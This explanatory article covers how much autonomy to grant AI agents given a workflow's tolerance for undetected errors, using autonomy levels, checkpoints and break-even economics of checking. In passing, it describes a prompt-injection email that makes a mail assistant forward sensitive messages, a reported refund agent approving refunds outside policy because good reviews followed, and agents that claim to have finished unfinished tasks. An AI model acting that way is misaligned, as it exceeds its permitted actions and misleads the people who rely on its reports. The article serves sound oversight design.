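# Matching AI agent autonomy to a workflow's tolerance for undetected errors

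## What does it mean for an agent to work unsupervised?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, it can use these tools to query a database, run code, send an email or pay out money. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process office paperwork, and they have to decide which tasks an agent may finish without anyone checking the result. Checking everything may take staff as much time as the agent saves, but if they check nothing, some mistakes will take effect before anyone sees them.

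Researchers have never settled on one definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds that leading AI companies still disagree. OpenAI's definition emphasizes doing a task on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own steps and tool use. The loop described in Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* is useful for thinking about checking. The model plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Because the steps aren't scripted, no one can vet them all in advance.

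Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the refund policy, issues the refund, tells the customer and closes the ticket. A chatbot in the same job would draft a recommendation, and a clerk would decide. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* points out that a reviewer can set aside a poor recommendation, but an agent may have completed the wrong action by the time anyone notices.

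Suppose the agent refunds a kettle that the customer bought two years ago, well outside the policy. If a clerk stops the payment, the error has been detected. An undetected error is a mistake that passes every check and takes effect before anyone notices it. It still counts if someone finds it in the accounts a month later, because the money has already gone. Something like this seems to have happened. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* retells a CNBC report of a customer service agent that approved refunds outside company policy because good reviews followed, and nobody noticed at first. The account is second-hand, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

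Error tolerance is how many undetected errors, and of what size, a workflow can absorb before the agent's costs exceed its benefits. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests a week and saves the shop $3 on each, after its own running costs. If a wrongful refund costs $30, the shop breaks even at 100 wrongful refunds a week, or one in ten requests. If the same agent handled wholesale orders, where a wrongful refund costs $3,000, a single one would cancel the week's savings. The tolerance would drop from one in ten requests to one in a thousand, even though the agent was just as accurate.

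### Capability, permitted actions and autonomy

Discussions of agents often confuse capability, permitted actions and autonomy, which are separate. The refund agent's capability is how well it reads a complaint and applies the policy. Its permitted actions depend on the access the shop has given it. The connection to the payment system might allow refunds of any size, refunds up to $50, or only viewing past orders. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without human direction or approval in a given deployment. A shop can give a very capable agent full access to the payment system and still require a clerk to approve every refund.

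A security example shows why the distinction matters. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, describes an assistant that summarises a person's email through a plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker emails the person a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards sensitive mail to the attacker. OWASP says the developer can prevent this by choosing a plug-in that only reads mail, logging in to the mail service with read-only access, or requiring the user to press "send" on every draft. The first two narrow the permitted actions, and the third lowers autonomy. None of them makes the model more capable of spotting the trick, and a developer who waits for that improvement leaves the mailbox vulnerable in the meantime.

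The vocabulary is inconsistent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses "agency" for the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which an agent's tools can limit. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital economy regulator, IMDA, uses "action-space" for the range of actions that tools and permissions allow, but also calls this "authority" and "capabilities", which invites more confusion.

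Offices have long distinguished between what employees can do and what they may do without asking. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at ExxonMobil, gives the example of an employee who could do a task alone but must still ask first, and applies the same distinction to AI agents. It gives an agent two ratings, one for what it can do and one for the autonomy the organisation allows it. The second cannot exceed the first, and the organisation sets it according to the possible harm, whether anyone can reverse that harm, and who is accountable for it.

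It is debatable whether an agent's general capability should limit its autonomy. Zheng and colleagues say that a weaker system may get more freedom within a narrow scope, but in their own table they limit a simple pattern-recognition model to the lowest level of autonomy whatever the task. Feng and colleagues allow a less capable agent to act alone on simple, well-defined work, such as an agent with only a calculator that runs in the background all day without supervision. Their view seems more convincing, because the person deciding on checks needs to know whether the agent is reliable at the particular task, and a general ranking of its abilities is a poor guide to that.

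If autonomy is a property of the deployment, we should be able to observe it in the deployment. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score autonomy by reading the code that runs an agent, without running the agent. They score the impact the agent can have and the oversight it works under. Feng and colleagues accept this as a first pass but object that code does not capture how the agent and its user interact in practice.

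### The five roles of the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, so they sort agents into levels by what is left for the user to do. To show that the levels do not depend on capability, they keep the model, the tools and the request the same at each one. In the request, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

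At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, hands over the reading, keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any moment. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out most of the work and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes but may not be able to take over the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

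The difference between consultant and approver is the easiest to miss. In the example, the level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while the level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks the user to approve or reject it.

In the refund shop the roles would look like this:

| Level and role | What the clerk does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Handles the case and makes every decision | Looks up an order or drafts a reply on request |
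| 2, collaborator | Splits the case with the agent, edits its work, takes over at will | Goes through the order history while the clerk writes to the customer |
| 3, consultant | Answers questions and comments on the agent's plan | Runs the case, and asks how to read an unclear line in the policy |
| 4, approver | Says yes or no to refunds above $50 | Settles everything else alone unless it gets stuck |
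| 5, observer | Can read the log and switch the agent off | Settles every case |

Others who use the scheme have changed it, especially the top level. In Feng and colleagues' version, the observer cannot steer the agent. IMDA's adaptation has four roles, dropping the consultant, and the organisation may audit a fully autonomous agent's actions after the fact. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps all five levels but lets the observer intervene, and in one of its examples a supervisor reviews the exceptions that the system flags. "Level 5" can therefore mean that nobody opens the log or that a person reads the difficult cases every day, and the number of undetected errors differs greatly between the two.

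The levels also describe the user's role while the agent works, but not what happens to the work afterwards. A level 5 agent may write an entire report alone, and a reader may then check every line before acting on it.

### Where a check can sit

The strictest supervision puts a check before each action. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so the agent can read a calendar freely but has to ask before it sends an invitation. A looser approach uses checkpoints, which are chosen points in a workflow where the agent must stop until a person or an automatic check approves. Safin and Balta distinguish this from escalation, where the agent itself judges that it should stop and ask. A checkpoint stops the agent however confident it is. Escalation takes less human attention, but it depends on the agent recognising that something is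 wrong, and an agent that has confidently misread the refund policy will not escalate.

A user can also check an agent's plan. Anthropic introduced a Plan Mode in its coding product because a task with dozens of actions produced dozens of approval prompts, and users stopped paying attention to them. In Plan Mode, the user reads, edits and approves the whole plan before anything happens, and can still step in later. This should catch a wrong approach, but it is less likely to catch a mistake in carrying out a sound one, such as a refund to the wrong account.

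A person can also wait to check the agent's work until it is finished. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent prepares a complete case file, and an official signs it off before the agent writes to the official record. Similarly, the refund shop could have the agent queue the day's refunds for a clerk to review at four o'clock. This only works where the product can wait, and a live conversation with an angry customer mostly cannot.

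A check on a sample comes later still, after the actions have taken effect, so it cannot prevent an undetected error. It can show that the agent has been repeating a mistake, so that the shop can stop the run and repair some of the damage.

The last option is to check nowhere.

### When the check has moved and when it has gone

Most of the work that companies describe as unsupervised is still checked in some other way. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells workplace automation, gave IMDA a case study of the agent that handles the company's internal IT requests. For password resets, access requests and status inquiries, which make up about 60% of tickets, Dayos describes the agent as fully automated, with no human engineer involved. But Dayos has replaced the engineer's check with two others. The employee who raised the ticket, and who knows whether the password now works, confirms the agent's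 proposed fix or pushes back. Every two weeks, a reviewer also audits a cross-section of the agent's decisions.

The arrangement that works for passwords would work less well for refunds. A customer whose valid claim the agent rejects will probably complain, but one who receives money the shop did not owe has no reason to report it, so the arrangement would miss the mistakes that cost the shop money.

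A check can also be set before the agent starts. At the second-highest level in Zheng and colleagues' scheme, people set goals and limits beforehand and do not watch the steps, so the design needs the care that once went into supervision. A spending limit is this kind of check if something enforces it, such as a payment system that refuses any refund above $50. An instruction to the agent to stay below $50 is weaker. IMDA recommends building approval controls into the system itself where possible, because an agent may "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

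It can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent is working unsupervised. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that an agent that looks autonomous in the company's data may have its work reviewed later by a human, where Anthropic cannot see it. The form of supervision also varies within a single product, since experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often.

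An agent's action is unchecked when nobody is assigned to review it, no automatic test runs before it takes effect, and the people affected have no reason to report the effect. A log alone is not a check. OWASP lists logging and monitoring among the measures that limit damage but do not prevent it, and they limit damage only if a person or program reads the log and responds. Similarly, an off-switch helps only if someone learns there is a reason to use it.

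### One model, several levels

The Dayos agent's autonomy varies by type of ticket. For about 30% of tickets, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but a qualified engineer must sign off before anything runs. It is not allowed to handle another 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software to live systems, though the model could presumably attempt all of them.

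Safin and Balta describe the same range across whole systems. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard can run almost alone, because it can read records but not alter them. An agent that updates official records or sends formal notices may suit the same office, as long as a person triggers each step. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so the less damage it should be able to do. Requiring approval does not remove the need for this limit. Safin and Balta treat reversibility (whether anyone can undo an action, how quickly and at what cost) as a property of the action, and a manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits code to a repository, where a programmer can restore the earlier version, with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical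 process.

Dayos sorted its ticket types by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. None of these criteria is about how good the model is, so the same model has full autonomy on some tickets and none on others. Ignoring model quality also leaves a gap, because a harmless, reversible type of ticket that the agent got wrong half the time would still qualify for full automation. Dayos would have to learn of the problem from annoyed employees or the next audit.

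## When is it worth checking an agent's work?

Whether to check an agent's work depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how often the agent errs, how many of its errors a check would catch, and what the check costs. A short calculation combines these factors.

Suppose the online shop gives an agent a second job, entering and paying supplier invoices, and a clerk can check each payment before it goes out. Let p be the probability that the agent gets an invoice wrong, and d the detection rate, meaning the share of errors that the clerk catches. A caught error costs r to repair, and a missed error costs L, including all its consequences. Each check costs k whether or not it finds an error.

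Without the check, the shop expects to lose p × L on each invoice. With the check, it pays k every time, pays r for the errors the clerk catches, and still loses L on the ones the clerk misses:

cost without a check = p × L

cost with a check = k + p × d × r + p × (1 − d) × L

The check is worth having when it makes the total smaller. Subtracting one line from the other gives the break-even rule:

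p × d × (L − r) > k

The left side is the average amount a check saves, before subtracting the cost of the check itself. We subtract the repair cost from the loss because the shop still has to pay to fix an error that the check catches.

Suppose an agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, and a clerk who checks every invoice catches 80% of the errors. Each check costs $4 of the clerk's time, and each repair costs $10. The clerk then catches an error on 1.6% of invoices, and the value of catching it depends on how much money would be lost if it went undetected.

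| Loss from a missed error | Average saving from the check | Cost of the check | Net result per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.80 | $4 | $3.20 worse off |
| $260 | $4.00 | $4 | Break-even |
| $5,000 | $79.84 | $4 | $75.84 better off |

The break-even loss is r + k ÷ (p × d), or $10 + $4 ÷ 0.016, which is $260. The shop should check invoices where a missed error would cost more than that and let the rest through. It can also hold the loss fixed and calculate the error rate above which checking pays, which is one in ten for the $60 invoices and about one in a thousand for the $5,000 invoices.

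If the agent improves and gets only 0.5% of invoices wrong, the break-even loss rises to $1,010. If the clerk gets tired and catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, it rises to $510. Both changes mean fewer invoices are worth checking, but only the better agent makes the shop safer. Dropping a check because the clerk is bad at it saves the clerk's time but doesn't reduce the agent's errors. A cheaper check lowers the break-even loss. An automatic test that caught the same errors for 40 cents would bring it down to $35, making even the $60 invoices worth checking.

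### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories faced this choice long before AI, and the statistician W. Edwards Deming popularised a simple rule for making it. *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad* (Deming, 1989), the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, considers a manufacturer that can test each part on arrival or send it straight to the production line. Testing a part costs k1. If a defective part goes into a product, taking the product apart, repairing it and testing it again costs k2. The cheapest policy is to test no parts when the share of defective parts is below k1 ÷ k2, and to test every part when the share is above it.

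This is the break-even rule with d set to 1. Deming assumes that the test on arrival finds every defective part, and that any defective part that gets through will make the finished product fail a later test inside the factory. The replacement part costs the same either way, so L − r is k2 and the rule becomes p × k2 > k1. The remaining conditions, from SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), are that the calculation covers one kind of part at a time and that the factory has spares.

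The cheapest policy is to test every part or none, because each part has the same chance of being defective and testing one gives no information about the next. If testing one part saves more than it costs on average, so does testing any other. Testing half would use the more expensive policy on half the parts.

Deming describes a television manufacturer that spent 30 cents testing each integrated circuit it bought. Repairing a set later because of a defective circuit cost $30, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of the circuits were defective. The actual rate was about 1.5 in 10,000. The tests therefore wasted nearly 30 cents a circuit, or almost $18 on a set with 60 circuits, close to a tenth of what the set cost to make.

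In another of Deming's examples, a car maker pays $20 to test an engine. Repairing a bad engine costs $40 at that point and $1,000 after installation. Catching a bad engine early therefore saves $960, so testing breaks even when one engine in 48 is bad. Deming recommends keeping the test if 2% of engines fail, although by his formula skipping it would be slightly cheaper. Elsewhere in the chapter, he explains that the choice hardly matters near the break-even point, and that he would test everything there to gather information quickly.

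The assumption that a check finds every error is more realistic for circuits than for paperwork. Deming also describes a bank where checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500, and one transaction in a thousand was wrong. With perfect checking, each check would save 50 cents on average, so the bank should check everything. But Deming says that a person checking this kind of work may find only half the errors, or two-thirds at best. At one half, each check saves an average of 25 cents, exactly what it costs, so the bank would only break even. For people reviewing agents, d is often low too, for reasons discussed with the evidence on human reviewers.

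### Chow's rule for single cases

Deming's rule uses one error rate for the whole stream of work, but an agent is more likely to make a mistake on a stained invoice scan than on a clean one.

The equivalent rule for single cases comes from pattern recognition, where a program sorts inputs into classes. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when such a program should decline to decide. In his model, as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes it, a wrong answer has one penalty and declining has another. The best policy is to decline whenever the expected penalty for answering a case is higher than the penalty for declining.

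For the shop, declining means sending the invoice to the clerk, at cost k. If the clerk always corrects errors at no further cost, Chow's condition for doing so is p × L > k, where p is now the chance of an error on this invoice. If the clerk can miss errors and repairs cost money, the condition is again p × d × (L − r) > k, calculated for each invoice.

Estimating error rates separately for different kinds of invoice can change which ones are worth checking. Suppose a tenth of the $60 invoices are smudged, and the agent gets 15.5% of those wrong, against 0.5% of the clean ones. The average error rate is still 2%, and judged by that average alone, none of the $60 invoices would be worth checking. But a check costs $4 and saves an average of $6.20 on a smudged invoice and 20 cents on a clean one, so the shop should check only the smudged ones. It should still check every $5,000 invoice, because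 checking even a clean one saves about $20 on average.

It is hard to know which cases are risky. Deming says he could apply his rule to each batch if it arrived with a label giving its share of defects, but batches don't come with labels. A classifier produces a similar label for each case by estimating how likely it is to be right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes, which did better on remote-sensing images. An agent that is confident about a refund policy it has misread has the same problem. The shop would probably be safer sorting invoices by things it can observe for itself, such as a poor scan or a new supplier, than by the agent's stated confidence.

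### By hand, checked or unchecked

A check may fail the break-even test simply because it is expensive, which is no reason to trust the agent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power and accumulated knowledge are lowering the cost of automating a task faster than the cost of verifying it. Slow feedback and scarce experts keep verification expensive, and for some tasks it can cost more than it is worth even where it is technically possible. The business then has to consider keeping the agent off the task, as well as checking its work or accepting it unchecked.

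Suppose a clerk can enter an invoice by hand for $9 and gets 1% wrong, and the agent costs almost nothing to run. On a $5,000 invoice, entry by hand costs $59 on average, counting errors. The unchecked agent costs $100 and the checked agent about $24, so checking is the best choice. Now suppose the clerk catches only 10% of the agent's errors. Checking still passes the break-even test, because it costs $4 and prevents about $10 in losses, but the checked agent now costs $94, so the clerk should enter the invoice by hand. The break-even rule only compares a checked agent with an unchecked one, so passing it doesn't mean that using the agent is better than doing the work by hand.

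Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put all three options into one model. A worker delegates a task to an AI system with probability D, and spends effort s on checking whatever comes back. (They write d for delegation, but here d is already the detection rate.) The worker alone succeeds with probability w and the AI with probability a. The function φ(s) gives the detection rate at each level of effort. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand. The probability that the task ends well is

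success = (1 − D) × w + D × a + D × (1 − a) × φ(s) × w

The terms cover the worker doing it right alone, the AI doing it right, and the AI failing but the worker noticing and then getting it right. With H for the cost of doing the task by hand, A for the cost of running the AI and V(s) for the cost of checking, the cost is

cost = (1 − D) × H + D × [A + V(s) + (1 − a) × φ(s) × H]

The worker gains b from a success, loses ℓ from a failure and bears the cost. Once the worker has delegated the task, checking is worth

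(1 − a) × φ(s) × [(b + ℓ) × w − H] − V(s)

This is the break-even rule again, with an error probability, a detection rate, the net value of catching an error and the cost of the check. The net value is smaller than the full stake because redoing the task takes work and may fail. Here the worker also chooses how carefully to check. Huang and colleagues assume that extra care has diminishing returns, because a quick look finds the obvious mistakes but the subtle ones need recalculation or an outside expert.

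### Why small differences cause abrupt switches

In this model, a slight improvement in a worker's ability to check can move the worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything. For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff is a straight line in D, the number of tasks delegated. Each delegated task therefore changes the payoff by the same amount compared with doing it by hand, so the worker does best by delegating every task if that amount is positive and none if it is negative. A slight improvement in checking ability can be enough to turn it from negative to positive.

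In the paper's illustrative example, a small difference in checking ability can determine whether a worker should delegate. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. Suppose doing a task by hand takes effort worth 1 unit, and checking ability is scored from 0 to 1. The formulas imply that a worker who scores 0.35 should do every task by hand, while one who scores 0.36 should delegate every task and check it with about three-quarters of the maximum effort. That check catches about 35% of the AI's errors. The success rate falls from 75% to about 74%, but the worker is better off because delegating and checking takes less effort than doing the task by hand.

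The switch between unchecked and checked delegation is more gradual, because the worker can start with a little checking and add more. But if a cursory check catches almost none of the errors, this switch is also abrupt, and the worker should either check properly or not at all.

It is less clear how abrupt this change would be in an office. When Huang and colleagues let tasks vary in difficulty, or make heavy delegation increasingly awkward, the boundaries become less sharp. A manager with many clerks and mixed work would probably see a more gradual change, but shouldn't assume that checking will decline slowly enough for someone to notice.

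### Why a worker may check less than the employer wants

So far, the person who decides whether to check has also borne the loss, but in most firms these are different people. A missed error on a large invoice costs the shop $5,000. The clerk may face an awkward conversation, and would pay perhaps $100 to avoid it. Checking is therefore worth about $1.60 to the clerk but takes $4 of effort, so the clerk skips it. The clerk has done the same calculation as the shop with a smaller L, and is neither lazy nor fooled by the machine.

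Huang and colleagues model this gap by giving the employer its own gains and losses and only a share of the worker's effort. In their illustrative figures, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 units to the employer, and the employer bears 0.3 of each unit of effort. A worker who finds the task harder, at 2 units of effort by hand, and scores only 0.1 at checking does best by delegating everything and checking nothing. That leaves the worker 0.6 units better off and the employer 2 units worse off. For each unit of effort, the first bit of checking would return about 0.6 units to the worker and about 1.3 units to the employer, who would bear only 0.3 units of that effort.

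Buying a better AI system can make this worse. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70% in the same figures, a fast worker who is poor at checking switches from doing the work by hand to delegating it unchecked, and the success rate of the work falls from 75% to 70%. Rewarding the worker for success has mixed effects in the model. Paying for checking works more reliably, but the employer has to be able to see that the checking happened, and a clerk who clicks "approve" without reading leaves much the same record as one who reads.

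Huang and colleagues also apply the model to data from a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI help. The clinician alone was fully right on 17 cases and the AI alone on 14. Together they were fully right on 15, in about two-thirds of the time the clinician took alone. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The pattern fits the theory, but it rests on a difference of two cases, and Huang and colleagues present it as an illustration of how to fit the model rather than a test of it.

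### When nobody knows the error rate

All of these calculations need a value for p, and a past measurement works only if p has stayed roughly the same. Deming's rule assumes a process in statistical control, meaning that its results vary only at random around a steady average, and he warns against skipping inspection without knowing the defect rate. According to SPC for Excel, even a buyer with a no-inspection policy has to inspect enough to know that the supplier's process is still stable.

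That stability can be hard to reach. Papadakis, who supervised quality systems in manufacturing, compared the rule with several factory cases and found that practice followed it and that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. In several of the cases, full inspection stayed necessary indefinitely, although Deming had hoped that factories would improve until they could stop inspecting. An agent may be less steady than a factory line, because a new model version or a change in the instructions can suddenly alter its error rate.

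For supplies of unpredictable quality, Deming passes on rules from the researcher Joyce Orsini that a buyer can use without knowing the defect rate. The buyer tests everything if a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as a test, and nothing if it costs less than 10 times as much. In between, the buyer tests a sample of 200 and accepts the rest only if the sample has no defects. A missed error on one of the shop's $5,000 invoices costs about 1,250 times as much as a check, so the clerk would check them all. For the $60 invoices the ratio is about 12, so the clerk would check a sample first. Orsini's rules assume that tests find every defect, but they seem a sensible starting point for a new agent, until the shop has enough evidence to estimate p.

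The loss can be as hard to estimate as the error rate. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, held that no one can put a dollar value on an unhappy customer and the business lost as a result. He suspected that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on cost-benefit analysis in 1949, they would have voted against quality control or would still be studying it. This is a serious objection to treating L as a precise figure, but it matters less if the shop uses the rule to find the break-even loss. The clerk then only has to judge whether offending a supplier costs more than $260.

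### When errors come together

An agent that processes 1,000 invoices a week and gets 2% of them wrong makes 20 errors a week on average. If the errors are independent, nearly every week will have between 10 and 30. But if they all come from one cause, such as a date format that the agent misreads whenever a certain supplier's software updates, the shop might see no errors for 49 weeks and 1,000 in the fiftieth. The average is the same, so the break-even rule gives the same answer, but at $60 an error the bad week costs $60,000.

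Linked errors also weaken the case for checking either all of the work or none of it. Deming explains that a sample from a stable process carries no information about the untested parts. But when errors share a cause, checking a few items reveals a lot about the rest. Checking the first ten invoices of each batch would expose the date problem for $40, and the clerk could then stop the rest of the batch. So when work isn't worth checking in full, the shop may still do best to check a small sample.

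Independence between checks also matters. If one clerk catches 80% of errors, a second who catches 80% of the rest brings the total to 96%. At $4, the extra check is worthwhile when a missed error costs more than $1,260. But if both clerks overlook the same kinds of mistake, the total stays near 80% and the extra $4 is wasted. For critical work, Deming recommends having two people do the calculation separately, without seeing each other's method or result, and letting a machine compare the answers. He also tells them to stop and trace any figure they might misread, however long it takes, because one badly written digit could lead both to the same wrong answer.

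### When a loss could ruin the firm

Expected value is a good guide only for a business that can survive its losses. The shop can absorb a $60 error, or even a $5,000 one, and over thousands of invoices its results will settle near the expected value. But suppose the whole shop is worth $1 million, and one payment in a million contains an error that loses all of it. The expected loss is $1 per payment. A check that catches 80% of such errors saves 80 cents per payment on average and costs $4, so the break-even rule favours skipping it.

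At 1,000 payments a week, skipping the check saves $208,000 a year, but it gives the shop about a 5% chance of going bankrupt within a year and about a 40% chance within ten. An expected-value calculation treats losing the whole firm as equal to a million losses of $1, even though the shop would easily recover from the small losses and would not survive the large one. The owner also couldn't have much confidence in a figure like one in a million, because an agent would have to make millions of payments to establish it.

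Checking every payment wouldn't reduce the risk enough. If the clerk caught 80% of these errors, the shop would still have about a 10% chance of going bankrupt within ten years. It is safer to prevent the agent from causing the loss at all. The payment system could refuse any transfer by the agent above $10,000, and the owner could make larger ones by hand. Because many errors can occur at once, the shop also needs a daily cap on the agent's total payments. Otherwise, it could lose everything in a hundred payments of $10,000. The owner can set both limits without estimating p, by working out how much the shop could lose and survive.

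Hard limits delay legitimate payments, and someone has to handle the exceptions. A firm might reasonably insure against part of the loss instead. But a firm that relies on its own expected value will tend to set its limits too loosely, because it can't lose more than it has. If an error did $10 million of damage, the shop would count only the first $1 million in its calculation, and its customers and creditors would bear the rest.

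## Which errors go unnoticed, and which can be undone?

The break-even rule uses a detection rate and a loss, and both depend on the kind of mistake. If the shop's agent types a letter into the amount field, the payment system rejects the entry immediately. If it pays the right amount to the wrong supplier, the clerk may not find out until the unpaid supplier sends a reminder a month later. By then, the money may be hard to get back.

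### What exposes an error

Some errors stop a program. Code with a typing mistake won't run, and a faulty function fails a test if someone has written one for that case. Other errors leave two records that disagree. The shop's ledger should match its bank statement, so a clerk who compares them will find a payment that the agent forgot to enter. Sometimes a person harmed by the error complains, as the unpaid supplier does. All of these errors are easier to trace when they surface quickly. When a website goes down a minute after an agent changes it, the cause is fairly obvious, but a wrong figure that surfaces three months later could have come from any of thousands of actions.

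Many of an agent's errors trigger no alarm. A contract summary can omit a clause and still read well, and a changed quantity in a spreadsheet looks like any other. An agent can also report that it has finished a task when it hasn't, which removes the user's usual reason to check.

Engineers account for detectability with a standard method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the late 1940s. A team lists the ways a process can fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to detect). The team then multiplies the three scores and deals first with the failures that have the largest products.

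The multiplication has a well-known flaw because the scores are only rankings. An occurrence score of 8 doesn't mean that an error happens twice as often as one scored 4. Suppose the shop gives "invoice filed under the wrong category" 2 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and gives "payment to a fraudster" 8, 2 and 5. Both products are 80. But if the filing error costs $5 and affects one invoice in 20, while the fraud costs $5,000 and affects one in 1,000, the filing error costs an average of 25 cents per invoice and the fraud costs $5. In 2019, a joint handbook from American and German car industry groups replaced the multiplication with a table that considers severity first. The break-even rule avoids the problem because it multiplies probabilities and dollars, though the shop has to estimate them. The list is still worth making because the team has to ask how each error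 would be noticed.

### Documents that decay over many edits

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage language models do when they edit the same document repeatedly. They paired each instruction with one that reverses it. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger, so any difference is an error. Each run had ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The documents came from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography. For each field, they wrote a scoring program that ignores harmless changes. The program for recipes accepts 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g, but penalises 800 g.

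After 20 edits, the three best of the 19 models had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average, and all 19 averaged half. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field where most models reached that score.

Most of the damage came in sudden jumps. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a round trip lowered a document's score by at least 10 points out of 100, and these failures account for about 80% of the total loss. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 had a critical failure within the first two edits in 14% of runs, and within the first twenty in 55%. So a manager who tries the model on an edit or two and finds nothing wrong learns little about how it will do on a long job.

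Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, while the strongest did it mostly by altering content. A clerk can find a deleted transaction by counting the entries before and after, but has to compare the entries themselves to find an altered one. The ledger's total would reveal a changed amount, but not an expense in the wrong category. So a better model may make fewer errors and still leave a larger share of them unnoticed, which matters wherever errors build up, as in bookkeeping.

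Results were worse for longer documents. GPT 5.4 lost about 9% of documents of roughly 750 words and about 40% of documents ten times as long. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for editing files and running code, scores fell by another six points on average, though a less basic setup might have helped.

These figures count errors that nobody in the experiment tried to catch. A firm that kept the original and compared it with each new version would find many of them. The tests also included a lot of heavy restructuring, on which the models did worse than on local changes. The newest models tested date from March 2026. OpenAI's models improved from 15% to 72% on this test in the 16 months before that, so later ones probably lose less. The finding about sudden failures may hold for longer, because the stronger models still had them, though later and in fewer runs.

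### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can run automatic tests on an agent's work, but a test only covers what someone thought to test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows how much tests can miss. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written fixes for real problems in three open-source Python projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

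The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, after an adjustment for their strictness. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written fixes that the projects had adopted, so METR treats 68% as a perfect score.

Some of the rejected fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and those would have been undetected errors if the tests had been the only check. The maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, which mostly makes later work slower. The rejections therefore don't show that half of the code was broken. The agents also had no chance to revise after feedback, as a human programmer would, and the newest model was from 2025. In a small extra sample, the tests rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 problems.

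### When one AI checks another

A second AI can review an agent's work for much less than a clerk costs, but it may miss many errors. When Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to judge how well a document had survived editing, its scores agreed only moderately with those from their purpose-built programs.

A weaker model can also mislead a stronger one. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested main agents that have a second agent read a document store and then answer from its summary. With a weaker second agent, two commercial coding products, Claude Code and Codex, gave wrong answers in 20 and 44 of 180 runs. With a second agent as strong as the first, the counts were 0 and 1. In smaller tests on an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, the main agent made no errors in 59 runs when it read the documents itself and 32 errors in 60 runs when it delegated the reading. The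 main agent presumably could not see what the summary had left out.

An independent check is a test of the agent's work that does not tend to fail in the same cases as the agent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, offers a way to measure independence, designed for software security but applicable more widely. The share of cases in which the agent errs and the checker misses the error is

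escape rate = error rate × miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the agent and the checker tend to struggle with the same cases. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, ρ, compares the actual escape rate with the rate that independence would produce:

ρ = escape rate ÷ (error rate × miss rate)

The miss rate here comes from errors that someone planted without using the agent. A ρ of 1 means the two fail independently, and a higher ρ means they tend to fail together.

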